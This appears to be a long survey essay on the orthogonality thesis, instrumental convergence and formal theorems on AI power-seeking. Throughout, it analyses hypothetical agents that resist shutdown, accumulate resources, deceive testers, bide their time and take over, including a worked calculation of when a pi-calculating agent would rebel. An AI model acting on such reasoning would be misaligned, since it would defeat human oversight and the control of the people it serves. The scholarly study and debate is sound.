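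The agent would keep its goal because it needs some standard for judging a proposed replacement, and the standard it has is its present goal. The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why a supremely intelligent agent couldn't set that standard aside and see that preserving ecosystems is worth more than making paperclips. Häggström replied that an agent that switched would never have had the paperclip goal, because its real goal must have been to make paperclips until it found something worthier. He later admitted that this answer is somewhat circular, because it assumes that such stable goals are possible, which is part of what the objection denies.

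The equivocation is fairly easy to repair. In the LessWrong discussion that Cannon opened, Müller restated the argument by combining the claims about control and goals into one premise, that there is a realistic prospect of a superintelligent system that is out of human control and can also have any goal. The other premise is that if there is such a prospect, AI poses a risk of human extinction. No term in this version has to change meaning. Müller still questions whether one system could have both properties, which depends on how reflection affects goals. One commenter offered a computable relative of AIXI as an example of a powerful agent whose goal never changes. Another objected that AIXI can't reason about its goals, so it can't show what would happen to an agent that did.

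Human reflection is a better test, and it doesn't clearly favour Müller and Cannon. They describe an adult who, while playing chess with a young child, realises that the point is for both to enjoy themselves and lets the child win. A commenter replied that another parent might decide the child has to learn that the world is a hard place, and play to win. Both adults think about why they are playing, and their answers depend on what they already care about. Another commenter imagined an American nationalist and a Chinese nationalist who both become more intelligent. Each might drop some bad arguments without changing sides, because their loyalties came from history rather than logic.

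People also revise their goals because they have many that conflict. Someone who stops wanting chocolate after reading the fat content already wanted to be thin. An agent with a single final goal has no other goal that could conflict with it, so reflection could change its mind only if moral facts can motivate by themselves. That possibility depends on the same premises as the realist's objection. An agent that can reflect therefore won't necessarily revise its goal. Müller and Cannon have a better case if advanced AI turns out to have a humanlike mixture of goals, although even then reflection might not improve them. A commenter added that an agent might question its goal only millions of years after wiping out all life to make room for computers that study Go.

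Müller and Cannon accept that a highly capable instrumental system could do very significant damage if people designed or used it badly, and they end by saying that they may have made a mistake somewhere. They also consider whether risk theorists could rescue the argument by holding that no goal is better than any other. In their view, human extinction would then be a risk only according to some people's ethics, and there would be no way to discuss the matter further. Häggström calls that a straw man, because he is sceptical of moral realism and still discusses the merits of ethical positions almost daily.

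### Intelligence that comes with values

Dung argues that undermining the orthogonality thesis would require showing that an agent needs particular final goals before it can have or learn certain abilities. Heylighen tries to show something close to this using biology. Natural selection has given organisms internal mechanisms that warn them away from danger before it kills them. For example, an animal can spit out a bitter berry before being poisoned. Perception is selective in the same way, as when a bat's echolocation picks out insects to chase and obstacles to avoid. Heylighen argues that an agent without values to direct its attention would run into the frame problem. Even a chess game with 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns has 30⁶⁰ possible sequences, or about 4 × 10⁸⁸, more than the number of particles in the universe.

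Chess also shows the limits of Heylighen's argument. AlphaZero taught itself chess and Go by playing against itself, and it beats any human without searching every sequence of moves. It learned which positions deserve attention with winning as its only value. So an agent does need something to guide it to what is relevant, but this doesn't have to be kindness or common sense. Heylighen could fairly answer that a chessboard is a small, closed world, and that nobody has shown that one narrow value is enough to guide an agent in an open one.

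The philosopher Peter Railton, whose work Dung discusses, suggests that sensitivity to evidence and sensitivity to ethically relevant features may develop together, so that removing one would damage the other. Railton points to cognitive deficits in psychopaths as evidence. Dung replies that an agent can recognise what is right without wanting to do it. Dung also offers some evidence from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to maximise a reward that its designers specify. Such systems can become excellent at earning many different rewards, including pointless ones, such as points for moving in circles indefinitely in a video game. Dung leaves open whether so many different rewards could also produce skill at a wide range of complex real-world tasks.

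Even if intelligence always came with values, those values might be bad for humans. Heylighen writes that natural selection promotes selfishness, and blames an inherited instinct for dominance for many of history's wars, coups and poisonings. An intelligence that evolved by competing for resources would have values, and it might be much more dangerous than one with none. Heylighen is optimistic about AI because it has a different history. Developers and users select systems for being useful, and language models learn from text whose authors mostly condemn murder and theft. Given the prompt "Killing innocent people is", a model is far more likely to continue with "morally wrong" than "a type of motor sport".

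The pressure to please users is a reason to expect decent values from some kinds of training, not from intelligence as such. It also produces flattery, and Heylighen notes that chatbots have encouraged some people further into psychosis or suicide. Heylighen wants developers to build in guardrails because a model trying to save a user's job might look for material to blackmail the user's boss. Developers who selected models for military victory or market share would presumably get ones whose values served those goals.

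Current models' good answers about ethics are stronger evidence that they understand morality than that they are motivated by it. *SciFi-Benchmark* (2025), which tests AI systems on decisions drawn from science fiction, presents its results as a challenge to orthogonality, because systems approaching general intelligence seem to acquire common sense naturally. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) argues more cautiously that language models' strong moral understanding makes them less prone to exploit a badly worded goal, so we should not simply assume that a superintelligence would understand instructions poorly. That makes a literal-minded paperclip disaster less likely. But the same paper acknowledges that an agent that wanted to disempower people would have good reason to hide its plans. A sound grasp of morality would help it do so.

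### Impossible, or only less likely?

Only the realist's objection, and only if all three of its premises hold in full strength, would make it impossible for any sufficiently intelligent agent to keep a wrongful goal. It would not rule out a goal that was morally right but still fatal to humans, and it would not apply to agents below the required level of intelligence. Dung notes that an AI might overpower humanity by being better in a few strategically important areas, without being a superintelligence.

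Heylighen's frame-problem argument, if sound, would rule out any competent agent with a single fixed goal. Müller and Cannon's objection would rule out generally intelligent agents with stable harmful goals if it showed that general intelligence forces an agent to revise bad goals, but it shows at most that one argument for the risk is unsound. A weaker claim is that language models absorb human values from text, but this would make harmful goals less likely only in systems built that way. Petersen's argument would show only that harmful goals are less likely, and it doesn't cover simple goals that designers specify in advance.

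Häggström, following a suggestion by Armstrong, pictures an agent's goal moving through a space of possible goals as the agent reflects. The goal could settle almost anywhere under the orthogonality thesis, but would always settle on the one true morality under the Tall Order. An intermediate possibility is that it could settle at only a limited number of points. Designers would then have less freedom, and would have to find out which points were good and start the agent close to one of them.

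Because nobody knows which of these views is right, Häggström treats the objections as lowering the probability of catastrophe without eliminating it. For illustration, suppose the chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent if superintelligence does not automatically make an agent ethical, and zero if it does. Petersen's 30 per cent chance that it does would then reduce the overall risk from 10 to 7 per cent.

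## How could a harmless-looking goal lead to catastrophe?

An extremely intelligent agent could pursue one odd goal forever without harming anyone. Calculating pi, for example, takes a computer and some electricity, and the result does no harm. Anyone who thinks such an agent would be dangerous has to show that its goal gives it a reason to do harmful things along the way.

### One goal, step by step

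Suppose engineers build an agent whose utility is the number of digits of pi that it ever computes, and give it a data centre. The goal is clear, because anyone can check a digit, and the agent can never finish, because pi has infinitely many digits. The argument that it would come into conflict with people goes like this:

1. More resources mean more digits. With a second data centre the agent could compute more, and the same is true of a third and a thousandth.
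2. A shutdown means no more digits. The agent therefore has a reason to keep running, even though nobody gave it a wish to survive. Stuart Russell makes the same point about a robot sent to fetch coffee, which can't fetch it if it's dead.
3. People control the resources and the switch. They own the computers, the power stations and the land, and they want most of these for other purposes.
4. The plan that yields the most digits is therefore one in which people lose control of both, provided that the agent can carry it out.

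The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky had a similar worry about a program built to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers. The program might take over the Earth's resources to build more computers. Mathematicians proved the hypothesis with AI in November 2026, and the proof didn't need a planet's worth of computers, but this doesn't show what an agent with an endless task would do.

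Conflict with a capable agent differs from an ordinary industrial accident because an agent with a reason to stay in control would work against the people trying to stop it. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, contrasts this with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but isn't trying to spread.

### The drives and the convergent goals

Steve Omohundro expected powerful systems to have drives that include protecting and improving themselves, acquiring resources and keeping their utility functions intact. He defined a drive as a tendency that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted". Copying itself to distant machines would protect the pi calculator, for example, because a fire in one building would destroy only one copy.

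Bostrom lists five instrumental goals, and gives circumstances in which they lose their value:

| Instrumental goal | How it helps with pi | When it may not help |
|---|---|---|
| Self-preservation | A running agent can compute more digits | An exact copy could do the work |
| Keeping the same final goal | The agent will still want digits tomorrow | Others will make a deal only if the goal changes |
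| Better thinking | It finds faster methods | Reliable expert advice is cheaper |
| Better technology | Faster chips produce more digits | Development costs more than it gains |
| More resources | More computers can run at once | Rivals already own them, or they cost too much to get |

Bostrom gives the sea squirt as an example of an organism that stops needing intelligence. Its larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, then attaches itself permanently and digests part of its own brain.

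Resources have no such natural limit for a superintelligence without rivals. Bostrom imagines self-replicating spacecraft that could gradually colonise much of the observable universe for little more than the cost of launching the first one. Even an agent that cared only about its home planet could use the extra material to defend it, or to build computers that plan how to run it better. We can't predict from this what the agent would do, because it might find methods no person has thought of.

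Carlsmith groups these goals as forms of power, and cites an experiment in which something like them appeared without anyone asking for it. OpenAI trained two teams of simulated players to play hide-and-seek among movable blocks and ramps. The hiders earned reward only for staying out of sight, and the seekers only for seeing them. The hiders learned to wall themselves in with blocks, and the seekers learned to get over the walls with a ramp. The hiders, who had little use for a ramp themselves, then learned to take it first and lock it in their room so the seekers couldn't use it.

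It's a small piece of evidence. The players' world was very simple, and it's unclear how much they planned. Their trainers apparently wanted to see whether tool use would emerge, so they had no reason to discourage it.

### Useful, pursued, catastrophic, successful

The argument about pi runs together four claims that need separate support:

- Power would be useful to agents with a wide range of goals.
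- Many of those agents would pursue it.
- They would pursue it to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity.
- They would succeed.

The philosopher David Thorstad separates the first three in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, and notes that Bostrom's definition uses the word "implying" to move from usefulness to pursuit. Gallow rejects that inference in *Instrumental Divergence*. Being a billionaire would help Gallow achieve many things, but Gallow is very unlikely to try to become one, because the attempt would take too much time and would probably fail. To predict what an agent will pursue, we need to know what the pursuit would require, how likely it is to work, and what else the agent could do instead. People often say that an AI "will be incentivised" to get resources, which could mean either that having them would be useful or that pursuing them would be rational.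 Usefulness is easier to show, but we can predict behavior only from what is rational to pursue.

Some goals are better achieved without first seeking power. Gallow imagines a superintelligence whose only goal is to bring you a quart of milk from the shop as soon as possible. If it stopped to improve its own mind or hoard resources, you would wait longer for your milk.

Some people reply that a superintelligence could acquire resources so easily that the drawbacks would rarely deter it. Gallow answers that a drawback is something an agent doesn't want, so calling the drawbacks small assumes something about its desires. That's a fair answer if we know nothing about what the agent wants. It's less convincing for the pi calculator, because its only drawback is the digits it fails to compute. A more capable agent could acquire a data centre faster and so would lose fewer digits.

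Carlsmith makes a similar point about people. Few devote their lives to founding a billion-dollar company, but most would cross the road to collect a cheque for a billion dollars. People's modest ambitions may therefore reflect how hard power is to get more than how little they want it. Gallow and Carlsmith largely agree about human behavior, but they disagree about whether an advanced AI would be more like someone deciding whether to found a company or someone who only has to cross the road for the cheque.

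Other values can also stop an agent from pursuing something useful. Thorstad would not rob a bank even with a guarantee of getting away with it. The money would be useful, but Thorstad also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. Most people have a similar mix of values, and an AI might too. The pi calculator doesn't, so this example doesn't undermine the argument about pi, but it does limit how many other agents that argument covers.

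An agent with a bad goal might also never seek power. Carlsmith describes an AI that runs an electrical grid for two towns and, because of a flaw in its objectives, sends electricity to only one of them during certain storms. This could do serious harm without the system hacking into more computers or resisting its operators. Training might produce planners that don't consider seeking power, since developers will penalise any power-seeking they can see. But a system that understands the world well and plans towards a bad goal would have to keep overlooking a strategy that would help it, which Carlsmith calls "a delicate dance". Carlsmith treats instrumental convergence as an empirical claim rather than a truth about the concept of an agent, and lists it among the parts of the argument most likely to mislead.

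The jump from pursuing some power to pursuing a catastrophic amount is larger still. Most people want to be paid every month, few would rob a bank, and hardly anyone tries to rule the world. Thorstad notes that an AI that places slightly too much value on people drinking green tea has a flawed goal, but nobody needs to fear it. A catastrophe requires a much worse flaw. The agent might give far too little weight to the harm of disempowering humans, or its goal might be able to override any reasonable weight given to that harm, which Thorstad calls "rapid swamping".

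Penalties are especially likely to be swamped when a goal is endless. Suppose the engineers give the pi calculator one point for every trillion digits and deduct a million points if it disempowers humanity. The deduction will probably deter it while it has a single data centre. If it could earn a billion points by using the whole planet, the deduction would make almost no difference.

Thorstad doubts that advanced systems would get their goals in such a crude form. Russell imagined a superintelligence that is told to cure cancer as quickly as possible and gives every living person tumours to test treatments. Thorstad told the language model GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer with only that goal, then asked whether it would consider giving people tumours. It refused, and said that its goal was to save lives. Like the good answers about ethics that other models give, this refusal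 is better evidence that a model understands ethics than that it is motivated to act ethically. It also doesn't apply to the pi calculator, whose only goal is a formula.

### What it takes to promote a goal

Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, thinks the argument fails even earlier. On the usual view, an agent has an instrumental reason to do something if doing it promotes one of the agent's goals. Opening an umbrella promotes staying dry if it's raining and the umbrella has no holes. Bostrom's conclusion follows only if acquiring extreme amounts of resources promotes almost any goal a superintelligence might have. Whether this plausible-sounding claim is true depends on what "promote" means.

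The obvious definition is that an action promotes a goal if it makes the goal more likely to be achieved. This requires something to compare the action with, and comparing it with doing nothing gives the wrong answer in some cases. Suppose a job applicant will get the job unless they contact the department. Doing nothing is then the only thing that promotes getting the job, but it can't make success more likely than doing nothing does. Other fixed comparisons have similar problems.

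Sharadin's solution is to name the alternative each time:

doing A rather than B promotes goal G if P(G, given A) > P(G, given B)

A claim about what someone has reason to do can sound much more alarming than it is, depending on the alternative. Sharadin imagines a man called Brett. For almost any goal Brett might have, eating human flesh would serve it better than eating poison, which would kill him. He therefore has a reason to eat people rather than poison, but other people need to avoid him only if those are his only options.

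Sharadin applies the same test to resources. Acquiring extreme amounts rather than none would promote almost any goal, but an agent with that reason is dangerous only if those are its only options. A universal basic income for AI systems would ensure that it had others. A reason to acquire extreme rather than moderate amounts would be much more dangerous, but doing so doesn't promote most ordinary goals. Someone who wants to buy a stick of gum at the corner shop is as likely to succeed with one dollar as with a million.

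On a rival definition, an action promotes a goal if it makes the world match the goal more closely. If the goal is to count every grain of sand on a beach, counting one more grain promotes it, but acquiring another truckload of computers doesn't, unless the goal itself includes having computers. This definition helps Bostrom's argument even less, although Sharadin notes that its supporters usually also count raising the chance of success as promoting a goal.

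The pi calculator is the hardest case for this objection because it can always use more resources. Sharadin replies that Bostrom's conclusion was supposed to hold for almost any goal, so Bostrom would need to show that endless goals are common among superintelligent agents, and he hasn't. Sharadin also argues that even when having vast resources would be better than having moderate resources, trying to get them may not be the better choice, because the attempt is harder and can fail more disastrously.

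The first answer is good, and it moves the question to which goals AI systems are likely to have. The second depends on the agent's abilities. An expected-utility maximiser already compares each plan with the alternatives, as Sharadin recommends, and picks the one with the highest expected utility. The pi calculator will settle for less while trying to get more is risky, but it will go ahead once the attempt is safe. A basic income won't stop it, because even with a moderate amount guaranteed, the larger amount is still an option. Sharadin also notes that a reason to do something may be very weak and that other reasons can outweigh it.

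### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith offers a version of the argument that doesn't require a utility function or a single goal. It concerns AI systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power (such as science, strategy or persuasion), make and carry out plans, and understand how gaining power would affect those plans. In April 2021, Carlsmith, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, estimated the probability that each premise would hold by 2070, assuming that the premises before it were true.

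| Premise | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use seek power in ways that do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
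| This grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5% |
| That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5% |

Carlsmith defines an existential catastrophe as an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to humanity. The last two running products look the same only because of rounding. Carlsmith raised the overall estimate to more than 10 per cent in May 2022 but did not give new figures for the separate premises.

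Several of the reasons behind these figures favour the optimists. Carlsmith expects ordinary testing to reveal many problems before release unless systems successfully deceive their testers, and is unsure how common such deception would be. Companies and governments also have strong reasons to avoid causing a trillion dollars of damage, roughly six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina. But Carlsmith expects some developers to be reckless and to pressure the careful ones to keep up.

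These estimates are rough. Low and high guesses for each premise gave totals from about 1 to 40 per cent, and Carlsmith's central estimate moved between 1 and 10 per cent, depending partly on mood. Carlsmith also admits to discussing the subject mostly with people already worried about it. A group of superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting world events, later put the overall risk at 1 per cent. They thought serious damage would have a 5 per cent chance of leading to the disempowerment of humanity, compared with Carlsmith's 40 per cent. Changing only that figure in Carlsmith's table would reduce the total to about 0.6 per cent.

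There is also a case for a higher estimate. *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* argues that the report should focus on how we could reach a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely, rather than on how we might avoid one. The reviewer thinks the focus on avoiding catastrophe pushes everyone's estimates down, and mentions a related worry from Nate Soares about multiplying the probabilities of a chain of premises when there may be many separate routes to disaster. Carlsmith accepts that a catastrophe could happen even if some of the premises were false, so he treats the product as a lower bound. The first premise is also a forecast from 2021, and a reader who now takes it for granted can replace its 65 per cent probability with 100, which raises the total to about 8 per cent.

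### What a takeover would require

An AI that wants control of the world's computers might not get it. How far it gets depends on its abilities and on the opposition, and Carlsmith stresses that a system can be better than any human at many things without being able to do whatever it likes. It would face organisations rather than individuals, equipped with the best available technology, including other AI systems that do what people want. A hacker as good as any alive today might fail to breach the defences of 2050. Factories that make advanced chips also cost billions of dollars and are hard to hide. An AI would have an easier time in a world full of automated factories and laboratories, because it would need less help from people.

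People would also react to early failures. They have held back from technologies before, including human cloning and, after frightening accidents, nuclear power. But Carlsmith compares the problem to climate change, where emissions are still a problem even though scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896. More capable systems may also give fewer warnings, because they can better predict which attempts people will detect.

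Bostrom's clearest examples involve a singleton, an agent with no serious competition, and he admits that nobody fully understands how the reasoning changes when other superintelligences may exist. A latecomer might find that others have already taken everything worth having. But competition between AI systems doesn't guarantee human safety. Carlsmith points out that chimpanzees are powerless even though no single person or institution rules the world. Several AI systems with different goals might leave humans similarly powerless, whether they compete with one another or cooperate against people.

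Even an agent that could win might do better by cooperating. Suppose the pi calculator expects to compute 100 quadrillion digits if it behaves, 10,000 quadrillion if it takes over, and none if it tries and fails. With a chance *p* of success, its expected scores are:

- Cooperate: 100
- Attempt a takeover: *p* × 10,000

The agent will rebel if its chance of success is above 1 per cent. Now suppose that people offer it more computers in exchange for good behavior, so that cooperation is worth 2,000 quadrillion digits. It will then rebel only if its chance is above 20 per cent. An agent with a 5 per cent chance would rebel under the first arrangement and cooperate under the second. Better security also makes rebellion less likely, by lowering the agent's chance of success.

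*When should we worry about AI power-seeking?* (Carlsmith, 2025) gives three conditions for worrying that an AI will seek power: it can plan as an agent, its motives reach far into the future, and its incentives make seeking power its best option. Carlsmith expects AIs to meet the first two by default, but thinks the third depends on how easy a takeover is and how well people control their systems. The pi calculator example fits all three conditions, and meets the first two by design.

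An agreement that works today may not last. If the calculator expects its 5 per cent chance to become 50 per cent in a few years, it has good reason to accept the extra computers, behave perfectly and wait. The 2021 report raises the same worry about systems that act well long after release because open power-seeking isn't yet worth the risk. It also considers cases in which people can no longer remove an AI and decide to share power with it instead. The AI might, for example, have made so many copies of itself that people would have to shut down the internet to remove it. Carlsmith doubts that such an arrangement would be stable, because an AI with long-term goals would still have reasons to increase its share of power and would keep getting chances to do so.

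## What do the mathematical results on power-seeking show?

Examples like the pi calculator can't show that most goals favour keeping or gaining power, because we can just as easily invent an agent that wants someone to switch it off. A proof needs a definition of power and a way to compare the number of goals that favour it with the number that don't. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021) supplied both, and philosophers have since argued about what its theorems mean for real AI systems.

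### A robot with four places to stop

The theorems concern Markov decision processes, the standard model in reinforcement learning. A Markov decision process consists of a finite set of states, the actions open to the agent, and the probability that each action leads from one state to another. The agent's goal is represented by a reward function, which gives every state a number. The agent collects the reward of each state it visits, and a discount rate, written γ, sets how much later rewards count. When γ is close to 0, almost nothing beyond the next step counts, while when γ is close to 1, later rewards count almost as much as immediate ones. A policy specifies what the agent does in each state, and it is optimal if no other policy would collect more discounted reward.

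Suppose a robot stands in a hall with two doors. One leads through a passage to a cupboard, where the robot shuts down for good. The other leads to a landing, from which the robot can enter a kitchen, a library or a workshop. It stays forever in whichever room it enters. The robot can therefore end up in four places, and if it is patient enough, only the reward at the place where it ends up affects its choice.

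Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. To find the power of a state, they work out how well the agent could do from there under each possible reward function, and take the average:

power of a state = (1 − γ)/γ × average of (best total reward from the state onwards − reward of the state itself)

The subtraction leaves out the reward for the current state, which the agent can no longer affect. The factor (1 − γ)/γ stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

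Suppose each state's reward is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1. From the passage, the robot can only go to the cupboard, whose reward averages 1/2. From the landing, it can pick the best of three rooms, and the highest of three such rewards averages 3/4. The landing therefore has more power than the passage. But this depends on which reward functions go into the average. If they all gave 1 to the cupboard and 0 to everything else, the passage would have more power.

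### What "most" means

Turner and colleagues start with any reward function and shuffle its rewards, so they don't have to choose a set of reward functions. If the robot's four resting places have rewards of 10, 6, 3 and 1, there are 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 ways to assign them. The cupboard gets the 10 in six of these, and one of the rooms gets it in the other 18. A patient robot avoids shutdown in those 18. The count is the same for any four different rewards, so if every ordering is equally likely, there is a 75 per cent chance that the robot's goal favours avoiding shutdown.

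In the paper's sense, a statement is true for "most" reward functions if shuffling any reward function produces at least as many versions that support the statement as versions that oppose it. This is weaker than it sounds, because an even split is enough. Using this definition, Turner and colleagues prove two theorems about keeping options open:

- **States:** if state A offers a copy of everything the agent can do from state B, then A has at least as much power as B for most reward functions.
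- **Actions:** if going right leads to a copy of everything that going left leads to, and the agent can't reach either region by some other action, then going right is optimal for at least as many reward functions as going left.

A copy has the same layout but different states. For example, the landing and the kitchen form a copy of the passage and the cupboard, and the library and the workshop are extra.

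The proof pairs each reward function that favours the passage with one that favours the landing. Swapping the rewards of the passage and the landing, and those of the cupboard and the kitchen, turns the first function into the second. The landing is then the better choice because it offers everything the passage used to offer. Different reward functions remain different after the swap, so those that favour the passage cannot outnumber those that favour the landing.

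Exact copies are rare in realistic environments, as Turner and colleagues acknowledge. They prove a more widely applicable result for very patient agents, which compares only where an agent could end up in the long run. Such agents tend not to end up in any particular state they can never leave if they could settle in another state instead. Shutdown is usually such a state. In the video game Pac-Man, a player next to a ghost can die at once or move away and reach thousands of other long-run outcomes. Most reward functions therefore favour moving away, even though few resemble the game's normal score.

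The paper concludes that patient optimal agents "would generally stop us from deactivating them, if physically possible". It also conjectures, but does not prove, that they would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. The paper acknowledges that its theorems assume the agent sees the whole state of its environment and acts optimally, which trained systems rarely do. It also acknowledges that the theorems don't show when an agent that seeks power would take it away from anyone else.

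The definition of power does not guarantee that seeking it is optimal. Turner and colleagues describe an environment where one path leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and another to a state with a power of 2/3. Yet the path to less power is optimal for two thirds of randomly drawn reward functions, because the other path is a detour for those goals.

### Four ways to have more power

The agents in these theorems add up rewards over time, which is a fairly specific kind of goal. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney instead considers expected-utility maximisers that care about final outcomes. To represent ignorance about an agent's goal, Tarsney uses a random utility function that meets three conditions. First, swapping the utilities of different outcomes doesn't make the function more or less likely. Second, every region of possible utility functions has some chance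 of containing it. Third, the agent almost certainly isn't indifferent between all outcomes.

In this theory, a lottery assigns a probability to each outcome. An agent has more power in one position than in another if it can choose from a wider set of lotteries. Tarsney defines "wider" in four ways and, for each definition, proves how a random agent would choose between two positions, A and B.

| Kind of power | A gives more power than B if | A random agent is | Convergence |
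|---|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | A offers every lottery B offers, and more | More likely to choose A | Strict |
| Interiority | A extends B's set in every direction | Almost certain to choose A | Absolute |
| Permuted inclusion | A offers every lottery B offers, and more, once we relabel the outcomes | At least as likely to choose A | Weak |
| Permuted interiority | A extends B's set in every direction once we relabel the outcomes | More likely to choose A | Strict |

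Interiority is the easiest to see with numbers. Suppose a machine serves tea, coffee or soup, each with probability 1/3, and an agent could gain the power to raise any one of these probabilities to 1/2 and lower the other two to 1/4. An agent that values tea at 1, coffee at 0.5 and soup at 0 has an expected utility of 0.5 without this power. With it, the agent would raise the probability of tea and have an expected utility of 1/2 × 1 + 1/4 × 0.5 + 1/4 × 0 = 0.625. Every agent that prefers one of the drinks to another would also gain from the power, and would accept a small enough risk to get it.

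Inclusion gives a weaker result because the extra lotteries may be useless. Someone who only wants tea, and can already get it, neither gains nor loses from a button that dispenses soup.

Permuted inclusion lets us compare positions that lead to different outcomes, as the copies in Turner and colleagues' theorems do. The price is that extra power may not make a position any more attractive. Suppose position B gives tea with probability 1/2, coffee with 1/3 and soup with 1/6. Position A offers a choice of two lotteries:

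- tea 1/3, coffee 1/2, soup 1/6
- tea 1/6, coffee 2/3, soup 1/6

If we swap the labels "tea" and "coffee", B's only lottery matches one of A's, so A has more power. But anyone who prefers tea to coffee will choose B, and anyone who prefers coffee will choose A. A random agent is equally likely to have either preference, so it is equally likely to choose A or B.

Inclusion supports some of the items on Bostrom's list. A surviving agent can either act or do nothing, while a destroyed agent can only do nothing, so survival offers at least as many lotteries. Free information also can't reduce an agent's choices, since the agent can ignore it. Tarsney thinks the case for resources is weaker, because it assumes that they help with every possible end. Real choices nearly always involve giving something up, so few fit the definitions of inclusion or interiority exactly.

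### When we can't rank options by power

Tarsney also proves that no definition of power can both rank every pair of positions and predict which one a random agent is more likely to choose. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. In one position, the agent can rule out a single outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. In another, it can triple the weight of a single outcome, giving it a probability of 3/12 and each of the others 1/12. Which of these is worth more depends on how hard the agent is to please:

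| Agent | Rule out one outcome | Favour one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: nine outcomes are worth 1 and one is worth 0 | 1 | 11/12 |
| Hard to please: one outcome is worth 1 and nine are worth 0 | 1/9 | 1/4 |

The easy-to-please agent wants protection from the one bad outcome, while the other wants a better chance of the one good outcome. If we don't know which type of agent is more common, we can't predict which position a random agent would choose.

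This problem does not arise for an agent with absolute power, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No position is better for an expected-utility maximiser, whether it is easy or hard to please, and nearly absolute power is almost as attractive. The results therefore predict more about a superintelligence with a good chance of controlling everything than about an AI with many rivals. Even the superintelligence might not try to take control if it expected to do very well anyway, or if the attempt would greatly set back its goals.

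An agent can have power in this sense without reducing anyone else's. Tarsney imagines friends ordering pizza who are all so deferential that they would accept any toppings one of them suggested. Each friend has absolute power over the pizza. Power becomes a source of conflict when agents want different things and won't give way. Tarsney leaves open exactly when an agent has reason to disempower others.

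### Random desires without a drive to survive

Gallow also gives an imaginary superintelligence random desires, but finds less support for Bostrom's list. In Gallow's model, the agent assigns a score to each way the whole history of the world could go, including its own choices. Every history has the same expected score, the actual score is as likely to be above that as below it, and knowing one history's score doesn't help us predict another's. Because the histories include the agent's choices, it can dislike a means as well as an end. For example, an agent that wants to calculate pi might prefer not to interrupt its calculations to disempower humanity.

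Gallow proves that, given any two plans, such an agent is equally likely to prefer either one. With more than two options, however, it is more likely to choose some than others, and Gallow identifies three such biases.

One is towards leaving less to chance. An act that is certain to produce one history gets that history's full score, whether high or low. An act that could produce many histories gets an average of their scores, which will usually be closer to the middle. The predictable act is therefore more likely to be the best option, and also more likely to be the worst. If scores follow a bell curve, the spread of an act's expected utility is proportional to the square root of the sum of its squared probabilities:

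- One certain history: √(1²) = 1
- Two equally likely histories: √(0.5² + 0.5²) ≈ 0.71
- Four equally likely histories: √(4 × 0.25²) = 0.5

The bias can be small. In Gallow's illustration with three acts, their chances of being the best are 38, 33 and 29 per cent.

The agent is also biased towards keeping its desires. Suppose it can keep them and then choose between two prizes, or change them in a way that guarantees it will pick the first prize. Keeping its desires leaves two possible histories, while changing them leaves only one. If all three histories are equally likely to be its favourite, it keeps its desires two times out of three. Gallow expects the same mechanism to work in many other decisions, but not all, since an agent might, for example, want to push a button that changes its desires.

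Finally, the agent is biased towards having more choices later. Suppose it plays a game in which it sees one prize a day and can either take it, which ends the game, or wait for the next. If there are ten prizes and its order of preference among them is random, it will take the first only if that is its favourite, which is a one-in-ten chance.

None of these is a bias towards survival or resources as such. Gallow imagines an agent that can take a safe option and end the game, or play Russian roulette and, if it survives, face the same choice again. An agent that picks a plan at the start and sticks to it is much more likely to play than to take the safe option, because many more plans begin with playing. Better technology or a better mind might make the future harder to predict, which would count against them. Killing all humans might also make it harder to predict, since their response would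 be hard to foresee, and might leave the agent with fewer choices, because other agents tend to create new decisions.

Gallow adds that one action can be more likely than another and still be unlikely. People asked to pick a number between one and a billion favour round numbers, but hardly anyone will pick exactly 500,000,000.

A commenter on an online draft of Gallow's *Instrumental Convergence?* objected that the relevant measure is how often the best plan overall begins with a step like improving technology, rather than how plans compare in pairs. In an adapted version of the commenter's example, an agent has ten moves to raise a number as far as it can. Ten ordinary moves add 0.01 each, for a total of 0.1. If the agent spends its first move on better technology, the other nine add 0.1 each, for a total of 0.9. An agent that wanted to lower the number would also improve its technology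 first.

Gallow replied that powerful plans may be more numerous but also less predictable, and that it was hard to know which effect would be larger. The commenter then removed both effects by assuming a fully predictable world and a fixed number of moves. If the scores of different histories are unrelated, as Gallow assumes, better technology then has no special advantage. It helps only an agent that values similar histories similarly, such as one that always prefers a higher number to a lower one. Another commenter thought that realistic desires would nearly always have this pattern. That seems right, and it gives reason to doubt that Gallow's negative results would apply to an agent with a simple goal.

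### Three objections to the theorems

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad accepts Turner and colleagues' mathematics but rejects it as an argument that AI will cause a catastrophe. One objection is "premise shifting". The argument needs to show that an AI would try to disempower humanity, but the theorems show at most that it would avoid shutdown. If an AI was already trying to take over, avoiding shutdown might prevent people from stopping it, but this doesn't explain why the AI would try. Turner and colleagues define power as being well placed to achieve one's goals, and an agent that only wanted to save the whales would want that too.

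Thorstad's "threat durability" objection is that a small change to the environment would remove the danger. Suppose we replace the robot's cupboard with Dreamland, a group of 97 linked states in which it does harmless things such as counting sheep. It can move freely within Dreamland but never leave. The robot now has 100 resting places, so its favourite is in Dreamland in 97 per cent of the orderings, compared with the 25 per cent in which it favoured the cupboard. For people outside, an AI that counts sheep forever is about as harmless as one that is off.

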